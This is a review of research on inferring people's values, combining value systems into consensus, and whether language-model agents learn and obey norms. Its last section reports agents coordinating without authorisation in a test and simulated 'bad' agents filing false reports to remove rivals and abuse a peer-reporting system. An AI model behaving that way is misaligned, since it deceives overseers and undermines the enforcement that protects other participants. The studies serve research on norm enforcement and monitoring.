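Maya dislikes changing trains, and to her efficiency means arriving early. Tom dislikes sitting for three hours, but considers the direct train more efficient because he can work without interruption. They make the same choice for opposite reasons, so a program given only their choices could not tell them apart. If they also tell it which journey is more comfortable and which is more efficient, it can learn what each of them means by those words, and then infer from the choice which value matters more to each.

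In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (2023), Enrico Liscio and colleagues divided the work of finding out people's values into three steps. The first identifies the values relevant to a decision, the second estimates each person's value system, and the third combines the value systems of a group. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues point out in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that these steps leave out the grounding. For example, a program could complete all three without learning which train is more comfortable.

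### Values in an energy survey

For the first step, Liscio and other colleagues developed Axies in 2021, a method in which people and software together identify the values specific to one context. A Dutch survey on energy policy shows how much human judgement this step can involve. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) uses the answers of 1,376 people whom the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân consulted in 2020. Participants divided 100 points among six policies and could explain each choice in writing, and 876 of them wrote 3,229 explanations. Four annotators marked the words that referred to values and agreed on a list of 18 values. Liscio and colleagues kept the five that came up at least 250 times: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. This cutoff made the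 analysis manageable, but it would have dropped a value that mattered a great deal to a small group.

They then compare five ways to estimate how each participant ranks these values. The simplest uses only the points. It treats a value as relevant to a policy if at least 20 explanations of that policy mention the value. A value's score is the total number of points the participant gave to the relevant policies.

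This method has a serious weakness. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to all six policies, so it always scores 100, and no participant can rank another value above it. All five values are relevant to the two most popular policies, "the municipality takes the lead" and "inhabitants do it themselves", so giving every point to either one produces a tie between all five values. Yet one would expect someone who chose the first policy to care more about leadership, and someone who chose the second to care more about self-determination.

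The written explanations can help. Suppose a participant gives 60 points to the municipality and 40 to large-scale generation in a few places, and explains only the first choice, citing the need for leadership. On points alone, cost-effectiveness and nature score 100 and the other three values 60. One method assumes that if a participant mentions a value, any unmentioned value that ranked above it was not relevant to that policy. Cost-effectiveness and nature therefore lose the municipality's 60 points and drop to 40. Another method breaks the tie between the other three values in favour of leadership, because the participant mentioned it. Leadership now ranks first, which seems right, but cooperation and self-determination also rank above cost-effectiveness, although the participant mentioned none of the three.

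Liscio and colleagues checked the estimates against the judgements of human evaluators and report that resolving conflicts between people's choices and explanations improved the estimates. They also tested a strategy of directing further questions first to the people whose choices and explanations disagree most, but it did not do substantially better than standard strategies.

### Meanings first, weights second

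Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, in their work on the value systems of individual agents, learn both unknowns, one after the other. They start with the groundings. For one value at a time, the program receives pairs of trajectories τ and τ′, each with a number

y = exp A(τ) ÷ (exp A(τ) + exp A(τ′)),

where A is a trajectory's alignment with the value. The number is 0.5 if the two are equally aligned and approaches 1 if the first is much better. This formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which usually gives the probability that someone prefers one option to another. Here it expresses how much better one option is.

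In their example, the city route has an alignment of -1.8 with efficiency and -2.0 with sustainability, while the highway has -2.1 and -1.2. Comparing the city route with the highway therefore gives a y of about 0.57 for efficiency and 0.31 for sustainability. Training adjusts a neural network's rewards until they reproduce such values of y. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the learned alignments then differ from the true ones only by a constant if a chain of comparisons connects all the trajectories.

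The program must learn how much better one option is than another because it later combines the values. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability scores the city route at 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the highway at −5.4, and takes the highway. If we measured time in units half as long, the efficiency figures would double, and the same weights would put the city route ahead, at −9.2 against −9.6 for the highway. Like the weight in ethical embedding, the driver's weights therefore mean little until we fix the units.

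Few people could say that one route is better than another to a degree of 0.57. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that people could instead rate each trajectory, and the program could calculate the degree of preference, y, from the ratings. But y would then depend on the rating scale. Ratings of 5 and 3 out of 5 give 0.88, while ratings of 10 and 6 out of 10 give 0.98, even though they express much the same opinion.

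The second step uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. The program starts with an estimate of a person's weights, calculates how often someone with those weights would take each action in each state, and compares the results with how often the real person does. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both steps only on simulated agents. In the firefighting task, the program learned professionalism and proximity from 10,000 comparisons for each value. The learned groundings ranked random pairs of trajectories correctly about 99% of the time with each of the six sets of weights the researchers used to combine them. The program also recovered the agents' weights to within about 0.002.

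In the road network modelled on Shanghai, which has 714 road segments, the values were sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned groundings ranked every pair correctly after 7,000 comparisons per value. This result is less impressive because the program's three inputs (fuel consumption, a measure of discomfort and travel time) were the same quantities that defined the values, so it only had to work out which input belonged to which value.

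The second step was also easier than it would be with real people, because the program used each agent's policy to calculate exactly how often the agent would take each action, instead of watching a limited number of trips.

### Why behaviour does not settle the weights

In inverse reinforcement learning, many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, which is a well-known difficulty. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of a person who always chooses option a over b and c. Any reward that ranks a first fits this behaviour, regardless of how it ranks b and c. They therefore learn the groundings from comparisons, which can include a direct choice between b and c.

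But perfect groundings do not guarantee the right weights. One simulated driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. The program estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, yet an agent with the estimated weights chose the same routes as the driver. Cars in this network use less fuel on faster roads, so a driver who saves time also saves fuel, and the program cannot determine which of the two the driver cares about. The estimated weights gave the right preference for 95% of random pairs of routes, the lowest of the ten value systems tested.

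The mistake would matter more if the roads changed. Suppose a steep new road takes 1 unit of time and 3 of fuel, while the old one takes 1.3 of time and 1 of fuel, and they are equally comfortable. The driver, who doesn't care about fuel, would take the new road because it is faster. The program would predict the old one because its weights give fuel some importance. To correct the weights, it would need to observe choices where the faster road uses more fuel.

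People also make mistakes, so a driver who takes a slow route may prefer it or may have misjudged the traffic. Liscio and colleagues cite the criticism that nobody can infer both a person's preferences and their rationality from behaviour without further assumptions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that agents choose rationally according to their values and consider other factors only to break ties.

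### One meaning, several groups

A society's members may weigh values differently without each being unique. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, therefore look for one shared grounding and a small number of groups, each with its own weights. They judge the result by three measures, all between 0 and 1:

- Coherence is how well the shared grounding matches people's own judgements about each value. The program finds the share of pairs on which the grounding and a person disagree, averages this over all people and values, and subtracts it from 1.
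- Representativeness is the same calculation for overall preferences, with each person compared to the value system of their group.
- Conciseness is the share of pairs on which the two most similar groups disagree. If it is 0, at least two groups have the same preferences and one of them is unnecessary.

Using more groups usually improves representativeness but reduces conciseness. The program prioritizes coherence so that it does not distort a value's meaning to make the groups fit better.

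This study used a Swiss survey in which 388 train travellers each answered nine questions about which of two journeys they would choose. Representativeness rose from 0.807 with a single group to 0.845 with three groups, which amounts to one more correctly matched choice for every three travellers.

| Main value of the group | Travellers | Weights for time, cost and comfort | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
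| Comfort | 262 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 0.865 |
| Time efficiency | 88 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 0.797 |
| Cost efficiency | 38 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 0.816 |

About 23% of the time group were travelling on business, compared with 9% of all travellers. The program had no data on the purpose of the trips, so this is some evidence that the group is real. Shoppers were twice as common in the cost group as in the whole sample, but in a group of 38 that means about six people instead of three. The number of groups was partly the researchers' choice. The score that combines conciseness and representativeness was best for two groups, but they preferred three because two hardly represented people better than one.

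Coherence was a perfect 1, but no traveller had said which journey was more comfortable. The researchers decided that a journey was more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and less time between trains, and the network learned to reproduce their rule. In 28% of the comparisons, neither journey was better on both counts, so the network could rank either one as more comfortable. It also had data on price and travel time, so it could count a cheaper or faster train as more comfortable. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that this freedom explains why comfort received almost all the weight when there was only one group. The high weight on comfort in the table may have the same cause. If so, it reflects what the network came to treat as comfort more than what the travellers value.

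### A policy for each group

The 2026 paper on societies extends the method to sequences of actions and to learning a policy for each group. The program repeatedly puts each agent in the group that fits it best, then adjusts the shared grounding and the groups' weights. Meanwhile, it trains a policy that takes a set of weights as input. The program regularly has agents compare this policy's trajectories, both overall and for each value.

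The agents are again simulated. The 15 firefighters have five value systems between them, and the 28 drivers, who weigh achievement, safety and comfort, have 14. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compare the new method with their 2025 method, which gathers no more answers after the start, and with PbMORL, an existing algorithm that learns several rewards from preferences but does not form groups. Another algorithm, which is given the true rewards, provides a benchmark for the policies. The last column of the table gives the hypervolume (the quality measure used above for tax systems) of the groups' policies as a share of this benchmark.

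| Task and method | Representativeness | Coherence | Conciseness | Quality of policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters, 2025 method | 0.915 | 0.86 | 0.163 | 0% |
| Firefighters, PbMORL | 0.922 | 0.89 | 0.067 | 77% |
| Firefighters, new method | 0.968 | 0.96 | 0.049 | 96% |
| Drivers, 2025 method | 0.771 | 0.70 | 0.051 | 39% |
| Drivers, PbMORL | 0.890 | 0.76 | 0.031 | 97% |
| Drivers, new method | 0.908 | 0.84 | 0.044 | 95% |

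The new method is clearly the best for the firefighters. For the drivers, its policies are about as good as PbMORL's, and it uses fewer groups. It finds four or five groups of firefighters, close to the true number of value systems, but only four to six groups of drivers, although there are 14.

In the first row, the 2025 method matched more than 91% of the firefighters' preferences, yet the policies trained on its rewards were useless. An agent that maximises a learned reward can find behaviour that the comparisons never covered and that the reward scores too highly. The new method addresses this by repeatedly asking about the behaviour that the current policy produces.

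The program asks a great many questions, however. With the published settings for the firefighters, it asks 11 agents to compare 300 pairs of trajectories each, and does this 400 times. That makes 1.32 million answers, or an average of 88,000 for each of the 15 agents. A person who spent ten seconds on each pair would need more than 240 hours. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that their questions are easier than PbMORL's, because agents answer only for their own value system, but they accept that real applications would have to ask fewer.

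### Do people agree on what a value means?

Both 2026 papers assume, without testing it, that the members of a society largely agree on what each value means. The researchers gave all the simulated agents in each task the same meaning for each value, so the agents could not disagree about it. In the Swiss study, the researchers supplied the meanings themselves.

The paper on societies mentions medicine as a real case of near-agreement and cites the user study planned by Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues. But a planned study has no answers yet, so it cannot show that doctors and nurses agree. Two groups that used the uHelp app meant different things by fairness, which is evidence against the assumption. The paper on individual agents acknowledges this example, and also that the assumption may fail in multicultural societies.

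Coherence does not reliably reveal such disagreements. Suppose one person in ten understands a value differently from the rest, and the two meanings conflict on 40% of pairs. A program that learned the majority's meaning perfectly would have a coherence of 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96, the same as the new method achieved with firefighters who agreed completely. Coherence can also be low when people agree. The drivers agreed completely too, but the new method's coherence for comfort was only 0.75 because it had not learned the value well.

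A better test would be to give several people the same pairs and count how often they agree about each value, before training anything.

If the assumption is false, a program can predict someone's choices and still be wrong about what they value. Suppose most travellers share Maya's idea of comfort and efficiency, and the program applies it to Tom. He chooses a train that the program rates as more comfortable and less efficient, so it infers that he cares most about comfort, when he cares most about efficiency. It then puts him in Maya's group, and the mistake shows only when he and Maya want different trains. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that future work could learn a separate grounding for each agent. This would allow for people like Tom, but the program could no longer pool everyone's answers to learn what a value means, so each person would probably have to answer even more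 questions.

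## How are many people's values combined into one?

Even if a program has learned what each resident of a town values, those values alone don't determine what the town should do when residents disagree. Someone has to choose how to combine them, and different methods can lead to opposite decisions.

### Values first or people first

Sierra and colleagues describe two ways to combine individual preferences into a single group preference. The first combines each person's preferences across all the values, then combines the results across people. The second combines everyone's preferences for each value, then combines the results across values. Each method has two steps, so a designer has four functions to choose.

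Suppose two neighbours, Dina and Omar, judge a proposed change by equality and safety.

| | Equality | Safety | Worst of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 0.8 | -0.2 | -0.2 |
| Omar | -0.2 | 0.8 | -0.2 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | |

A cautious designer might judge the change by its lowest-scoring value and average over the people. If we take each person's lowest score first, the average is -0.2 and the group rejects the change. If we average over the people first, both values score 0.3 and the group accepts it. Averaging first hides that both neighbours think the change does some harm.

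Sierra and colleagues point out that the order of the two steps does not matter if both use the arithmetic mean, which gives 0.3 here either way. But with the mean, a gain on one value can cancel a loss on another, which the cautious designer wanted to avoid.

### A consensus with an adjustable exponent

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, look for the value system that is closest to everyone's. They let people differ both in how far they think each action promotes each value and in how much they care about each value. A program calculates a consensus on the first and then on the second, using the same formula. For a single number, it finds the x that minimises

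[w₁ × |x₁ − x|ᵖ + … + wₙ × |xₙ − x|ᵖ]^(1/p),

where xᵢ is person i's number, wᵢ is that person's influence, and p is an exponent of at least 1. For a whole value system, the program adds up the differences over all its numbers.

For example, suppose five people with equal influence give safety weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9.

| p | Consensus | Sum of the five distances | Largest distance |
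|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 1.84 | 0.46 |
| Infinite | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |

The consensus is the median when p is 1, the mean when p is 2, and the midpoint between the two extremes when p is infinite. Lera-Leri and colleagues took the formula from González-Pachón and Romero's work on social choice and call p the "ethical principle". They describe p = 1 as utilitarian because it minimises total disagreement, and infinite p as egalitarian, in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, because it minimises the disagreement of the worst-off person.

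However, "worst-off" here only means furthest from the consensus. A rich person with unusual values would count as worse off than a poor person with typical values. A high p also rewards exaggeration. If one of the people at 0.9 claimed a weight of 1, the median would stay at 0.2, but the midpoint would rise to 0.55.

### Energy policy and religion

*Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the estimated value systems of 795 participants in the Dutch energy consultation. The table shows each value's rank in the consensus, where 1 is the most important.

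| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Infinite | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

With infinite p, all five values tie. The same would happen in almost any large group, because a value ends up in the middle if just one person ranks it first and one ranks it last.

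The consensus on which values are relevant to which policies is even less informative. With p = 1, no value is relevant to any policy, because no pairing had majority support. Leadership came closest, as 45.2% of participants considered it relevant to the policy "the municipality takes the lead". With infinite p, every value is relevant to every policy to a degree of 0.5. In both cases all six policies look the same, so the consensus can't help the municipality choose between them. With p = 2, the consensus is just the ordinary average, though it does preserve the differences between policies.

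Both papers also combine the value systems of 34 countries from the European Values Study. The values are religiosity and permissiveness. The data come from the same questions about religion, divorce and homosexual couples that researchers used for norm selection. A number above 0.5 in the table means the consensus puts religiosity first.

| p | Equal influence for each country | Influence by population |
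|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| Infinite | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When influence depends on population, permissiveness ranks first for low p because large countries such as Germany and France prefer it. Religiosity overtakes it between p = 2 and p = 3 because a higher p pulls the consensus towards Georgia, the most religious country, with a score of 0.94. With infinite p, population no longer matters. The consensus on religiosity is then 0.58, halfway between the scores of Georgia and the Czech Republic (0.22), and the other 32 countries have no effect on it.

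Some of these figures are not the only possible answers. Exactly 17 countries lean each way, and the two in the middle are Lithuania at 0.48 and Russia at 0.51. When countries have equal influence and p = 1, every number between those two fits equally well. The algorithm returned 0.504, but 0.49 would have put permissiveness first.

Infinite p causes a similar problem for the judgements about actions. The formula then minimises only the largest disagreement over any judgement, so the other judgements can vary within limits. This probably explains why the consensus on how far divorce promotes permissiveness is 0.234 in the 2022 paper but 0.159 in the 2024 paper.

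### Choosing the exponent

Lera-Leri and colleagues advise a decision-maker to calculate the consensus for many values of p and plot how far each is from the utilitarian and egalitarian consensuses. At the transition point, the two distances are equal. This point was near 3 for the energy data and between 2 and 3 for the European data. Beyond a second point, raising p hardly changes the consensus. This second point was 13 for the energy rankings and 6 for the European preferences.

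The two parts of a value system can have different transition points. In the 2022 paper, with influence weighted by population, p = 2.5 was on the egalitarian side for judgements about actions but slightly on the utilitarian side for preferences between values. The decision-maker should therefore check that the chosen p is on the intended side for both.

They also recommend looking at the gaps between individuals and the consensus. In the energy rankings, going from p = 1 to infinite p reduced the largest gap from three positions to two and raised the average gap by only 8%, but the resulting ranking is the five-way tie. For the relevance of values to policies, the largest gap fell from 1 to 0.5 while the average rose from about 0.09 to 0.5, so the consensus was equally far from everyone.

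This procedure shows what a given p does but not whether that p is fair. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) gives advice on choosing p. It suggests p = 1 if people's values are similar, or if the outliers are a small group that wants to undermine the process, and infinite p if a minority needs protection, such as residents who need ramps instead of stairs and could never win a vote on their own. It recommends an intermediate p if participation is uneven, for example because wealthier residents take part more often.

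However, p responds only to how unusual someone's values are. A high p amplifies the saboteur's values as much as the wheelchair user's, and it does nothing for poorer residents whose values are typical. If too few of them took part, it would be more direct to give those who did a larger influence wᵢ. *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus* (2024) combines several p's instead of choosing one, and weights them so that p = 1 does not dominate the result, as it did in earlier methods.

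### When the consensus contradicts everyone

Abia and colleagues object that Lera-Leri and colleagues did not study the formal properties of their method. The 2024 paper cites earlier proofs that the distance formula has some desirable properties, such as anonymity, which means that the result doesn't depend on who holds which view. Abia and colleagues reply that these proofs cover only special cases, because a value system contains interpretations of values as well as a ranking.

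They give the example of two people who both put security first, but one wants widespread gun ownership for self-defence and the other wants strict gun control. The consensus will also put security first, but its interpretation of security may match neither person's. For example, averaging their judgements could rate carrying a gun as neutral for security.

Combining interpretations and weights separately can reverse a unanimous decision. Suppose Dina and Omar are deciding whether to close their street to cars. Dina cares mostly about safety and thinks closing the street would make it safer but ruin the shops. Omar cares mostly about prosperity and thinks it would bring in shoppers but make the street dangerous at night.

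| | Weight of safety | Weight of prosperity | Effect on safety | Effect on prosperity | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | -1 | 0.35 |
| Omar | 0.1 | 0.9 | -1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Consensus (p = 2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | -0.25 | -0.25 | -0.25 |

Both want to close the street, but the consensus value system opposes it.

Abia and colleagues propose combining people's values by a principle they call minimal decision divergence. Under this principle, the program should choose the value system whose decisions differ least from those based on people's own value systems. They have not yet turned the principle into a tested algorithm, and they expect it to suit cases with few options, since the program has to compare decisions about each one.

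To handle conflicting interpretations, they suggest giving everyone the same fixed definition of each value, or splitting a value such as security into public and private security. A program could also leave out any value that people interpret too differently. They recommend combining personal interpretations only when the differences are small. This rather limits the method, since handling different interpretations was one of its main attractions.

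### Correcting for people who don't vote

The main application so far is participatory budgeting, in which residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of a public budget. Turnout is usually low, although everyone pays for the projects. Abia and colleagues report that 137,622 people, about 6.5% of the population, took part in Paris in 2023. The sums can also be small. New York's participatory budget that year was $30 million, out of a city budget of $106 billion.

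In *Value Alignment in Participatory Budgeting*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2024) choose which projects to fund by considering both the votes and how well each project aligns with values. They tested this on two real cases and found that an egalitarian balance between the two criteria does not necessarily compromise what voters want. According to Abia and colleagues, the results largely satisfied both participants and non-participants. But non-participants did not vote, so their satisfaction presumably has to be inferred from the value system meant to represent them. If that value system is wrong, using it could add a new bias.

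### One consensus or several?

A single consensus may represent nobody well. If we split the five people above into a group of three and a group of two, and use infinite p within each group, the consensus weights are 0.15 and 0.9. Everyone is then within 0.05 of their group's consensus, whereas the largest distance from the single consensus was 0.4.

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that forms such groups while it looks for agreements. Each person states a value system and how far they are willing to move from it. The program can start by linking people whose value systems are close enough for both of them. In each round, people move towards the views of those they are linked to, but also back towards their original views. Links last only while the agreement stays within everyone's limits, so a person who won't compromise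 can stay out. No central server needs to collect everyone's values.

Moving a person's score on a value causes a greater loss when that person considers the value more important. If the score moves by d and the value has weight ω, the loss is (d ÷ (1 − ω))². In an example of friends choosing how to travel, two friends rate a private car 3 out of 7 for safety, but one gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.3. Moving the rating by one point produces a loss of 6.25 for the first friend and about 2.04 for the second.

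Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues also used the Dutch and European data and report that people were substantially better off than under existing methods. This is unsurprising because "better off" means closer to one's own value system, and by that measure the best outcome would be for each person to remain in a group of one. The measure ignores the disadvantages of having no common position. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, who also learn a separate value system for each group, at least check whether the groups differ enough to justify keeping them apart.

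A single consensus is easier to publish, criticise and apply. Abia and colleagues think even a rough one could help a small government that wants to use it for several purposes and can't afford a method designed for each. They also discuss deliberation, such as citizens' assemblies, where people can change their minds and compromise voluntarily. But deliberation is slow, depends on who takes part, and can push a group towards conformity or extremes.

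Whether several value systems can coexist depends on the decision. The uHelp app can use one rule for parents and another for a group that supports older people, but a municipality has to choose one energy policy, and a street is either open to cars or closed. When one decision must apply to everyone, keeping the value systems separate only postpones the problem of combining them.

Postponing the combination of people's views can still be worthwhile. If Dina and Omar each score the proposal to close the street first, their average score is 0.35 and the street closes, as both of them want. When the options are known, it therefore seems better to combine people's verdicts on them than to combine their values first. A consensus value system is more useful when the options are still unknown, for example when a city wants a standard for judging future proposals.

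## Can agents built on language models understand and follow norms?

Research on norms has traditionally used formal logic, which requires someone to encode every norm by hand. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, point out that this limits the research to simplified environments. An agent built on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can read a norm in plain English, such as a rule that agents must pay tax. It can also recognise many ways of jumping a queue from a description, even though nobody could list them all.

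An agent that can read a rule may still break it. AMELI, the platform for electronic institutions, blocks every late bid, whereas telling a language model not to bid late only makes a late bid less likely. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, trace such differences to how programs store knowledge. A classic knowledge-based system keeps explicit facts and rules, so a developer can add a rule permanently and check each step of the reasoning. A language model's knowledge is spread over billions of numerical weights. A rule in its instructions lasts only for the current session, and retraining the model to absorb the rule is expensive.

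The host of a platform can still put software like AMELI between language-model agents and regiment simple rules about who may send which message and when. A rule like "do not mislead customers" is much harder to regiment, because the software would have to understand the messages. Compliance with such a rule depends on whether each agent can recognise the norm, can judge which actions break it, and decides to comply. Some systems also rely on agents to enforce norms on one another.

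### Familiar norms in stories and comics

Early studies tested whether models can recognise a norm violation. In 2024, He and colleagues gave three language models stories set in a household and asked whether the characters had broken any of ten norms. In the same year, Savarimuthu and colleagues proposed using language models as the component of an agent that reasons about norms.

Chowdhury and colleagues extended these tests to pictures. They used five norms: knock before entering, don't litter, keep your place in a queue, be punctual, and offer your seat to the elderly. Each norm had six stories, in which someone obeys or breaks it and others praise, advise, scold or ignore that person. The researchers gave five models the 30 stories, both as text and as four-panel comics, and asked eight questions about each.

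The models answered 95% of the questions correctly for the text and 84% for the comics. GPT-4o did best, with 98.75% for the text and 92.5% for the comics. The hardest stories involved metanorms, norms about enforcing norms. In these stories, a bystander scolds someone for littering and also scolds the other bystanders for saying nothing. Median accuracy was 75% on these, compared with about 96% for ordinary violations.

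GPT-4o had also written the stories and drawn the comics, which might have given it an advantage. When the researchers redrew the littering comics with another program, GPT-4o still came first, though the stories were still its own. A more important limitation is that these five norms will have appeared many times in any model's training text, so the test shows that models can apply norms already covered in their training. All five models are also now old, and newer ones may well do better.

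### Learning a rule that nobody states

An agent that joins an unfamiliar community may have to work out the community's norms from what members do and what they punish. Gillian Hadfield and colleagues call this ability normative competence: noticing sanctions, attributing them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjusting both one's own behaviour and what one sanctions in others. Researchers testing this ability need norms that a model cannot know in advance, so they invent arbitrary ones, known as "silly rules".

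Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, made following such a norm a condition for joining a debate. Three language-model agents answer difficult exam questions, and two of them already follow a hidden norm, such as including a smiley or replacing "because" with "brimble". If the third agent's message follows the norm, the other two share their reasoning, which helps it answer correctly. Otherwise, they reply only "No response."

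A newcomer that could consult its last ten debates largely failed to learn the norms, even when Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, replaced the small one that usually played the newcomer. The researchers then added a "normative module", which edits the newcomer's message before it is sent. They tested four designs with three models on 48 norms. With the best design, which rewrote the message to resemble the other agents' messages without stating any rule, the newcomer followed the norm 61% of the time on average.

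Success depended heavily on the norm. Modules followed norms about inserting a symbol or phrase 61% of the time, but norms that required a word to appear an exact number of times only 17%. With one model, the best design learned to begin messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time, but with "zorbax" less than 2%. The two norms are equally simple, so the module probably had not understood either as a rule.

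Wynn and colleagues next gave the other agents personal habits that nobody enforced. The modules copied these too, and one module's description of the norm included three irrelevant habits along with the required symbol. Copying everything is sensible if it does no harm and nobody explains a refusal. So the researchers limited messages to 200 words and introduced habits that used up many of those words, such as opening with a sonnet. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a greater downside, but the modules kept copying. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the three models, both correct answers and norm-following fell by more than half.

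*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes one way to separate norms from habits, which is to look for collective behaviour that individual desires don't explain. One agent writing a sonnet would fail this test because the behaviour isn't collective.

The debate gives a newcomer little information, since a refusal doesn't show what was wrong. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the newcomer much more. The newcomer and several other agents move around a grid that simulates a café, shop or similar place. Any agent that breaks the hidden norm gets a red cross that everybody can see. The 50 norms include avoiding a certain zone, walking in one direction, queueing in a zigzag and taking seats in a fixed order. Breaking a norm is always physically possible, but each violation reduces the newcomer's reward.

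The newcomer has 200 steps to learn and can keep a record of the violations it sees. It then writes down what it believes the norm is and uses this belief in new situations, where the shortest route always breaks the norm. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer completes its whole task without a violation. Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, 55.3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol had 44.0%. The models sometimes learned from their own punishments, but they struggled to learn from other agents' behaviour and punishments, and training them on the task did little to change this.

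These experiments are designed to remove the main advantage of a language model, its extensive prior knowledge of how people behave. In a real café, a model would already have learned from its training data that people queue, and would only have to learn the local details. On the other hand, the experiments make violations easier to identify by placing a red cross above every offender, a signal that newcomers to a real workplace rarely get.

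### Knowing a norm and obeying it

When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm in advance, its success rate rose from 44.0% to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not learning the norm. Even with the norm given, it still broke it or failed to finish its task in about one episode in eleven, which would be a poor record for a safety rule.

Models that can answer questions about norms may also fail to follow them when acting as agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 benchmark of cultural and social norms on which models did much better at answering questions than at acting as agents on websites, where they broke norms more than 40% of the time.

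None of these experiments tests whether an agent can tell when it should break a norm. Li and colleagues count every violation as a failure. That is reasonable for arbitrary rules, but a driver stuck behind a broken-down lorry should cross to the other side of the road if it is clear. Value-based argumentation gives an agent explicit reasons for such an exception. A language model can also produce reasons, but those reasons may not have determined its choice.

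### Agents that report one another

If some agents are likely to break norms, a platform needs a way to enforce those norms. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents had coordinated without authorisation during an OpenAI test. Checking everything that so many agents do would take a lot of resources, so a platform might ask them to report one another.

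Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this in three competitive simulations, in which agents marketed products on social media, ran rival chatbots, or fished in a shared lake. Every agent's instructions contained the norms, such as a ban on deceptive claims. Half the agents were "bad". Some of these were built on a model the researchers had trained on unrelated data, either bad advice or insecure code. Others had instructions to win at all costs, some with hints or explicit orders to abuse the reporting system.

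In the simplest mechanism, the platform removes any agent that another agent reports. The bad agents used this to eliminate competitors. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the agents trained on unrelated bad data filed many false reports, although nobody had taught them to. The platform removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the same kind of agent mostly reported real offenders. Overfishing reduces everyone's catch, so even a selfish agent benefits from reporting it honestly.

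Ye and Steinhardt compared this mechanism with four others. The scores in the table measure how well each mechanism removed bad agents while sparing good ones, where 1 is no better than random removal. The first three columns cover bad agents trained on unrelated data, and the last covers all 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent.

| What happens after a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest of 12 scores |
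|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform removes the accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| A small language model checks the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| The same, but a false report gets the reporter removed | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Reports count according to the reporter's reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| The same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

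Removing false reporters worked very well against agents with orders to abuse the system, but it also punished good agents for honest mistakes. The last mechanism instead makes false reporters less influential. An agent's reputation is

(2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f)),

where v is the number of its reports that the checker confirmed, f the number it rejected, and k sets the severity of the penalty. Everyone starts at 2/3, which is just enough for one report to trigger a check. If k is 3, one false report lowers a new agent's reputation to 1/3, and it needs six confirmed reports to get back to 2/3. After two false reports, it needs 18. An agent therefore cannot keep its influence by mixing true and false reports.

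This mechanism came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, so it is a sensible default for a platform that doesn't know what kind of bad agents to expect. But the simulations lasted only 15 rounds, and agents were either good or bad. Ye and Steinhardt also did not test what happens when an agent tries to fool the language model that checks the reports.

### Rules that someone can check

Enforcement also depends on how a rule is worded. Suppose a restaurant that stores only check-in times asks a language model for a punctuality rule, and the model proposes disciplining anyone whom colleagues have seen arriving late. Nobody can verify a violation from the restaurant's records, because they don't show what colleagues saw. Kong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search*, try to prevent this by having a program plan the rule before writing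 it.

The plan has five parts: whom the rule covers, what triggers it, what it requires, what counts as evidence, and what happens next. The program collects options for each part from templates, the organisation's records and a language model. It then tries 200 random changes, keeping those that improve an internal score and occasionally one that doesn't. Finally, it turns the resulting plan into a sentence.

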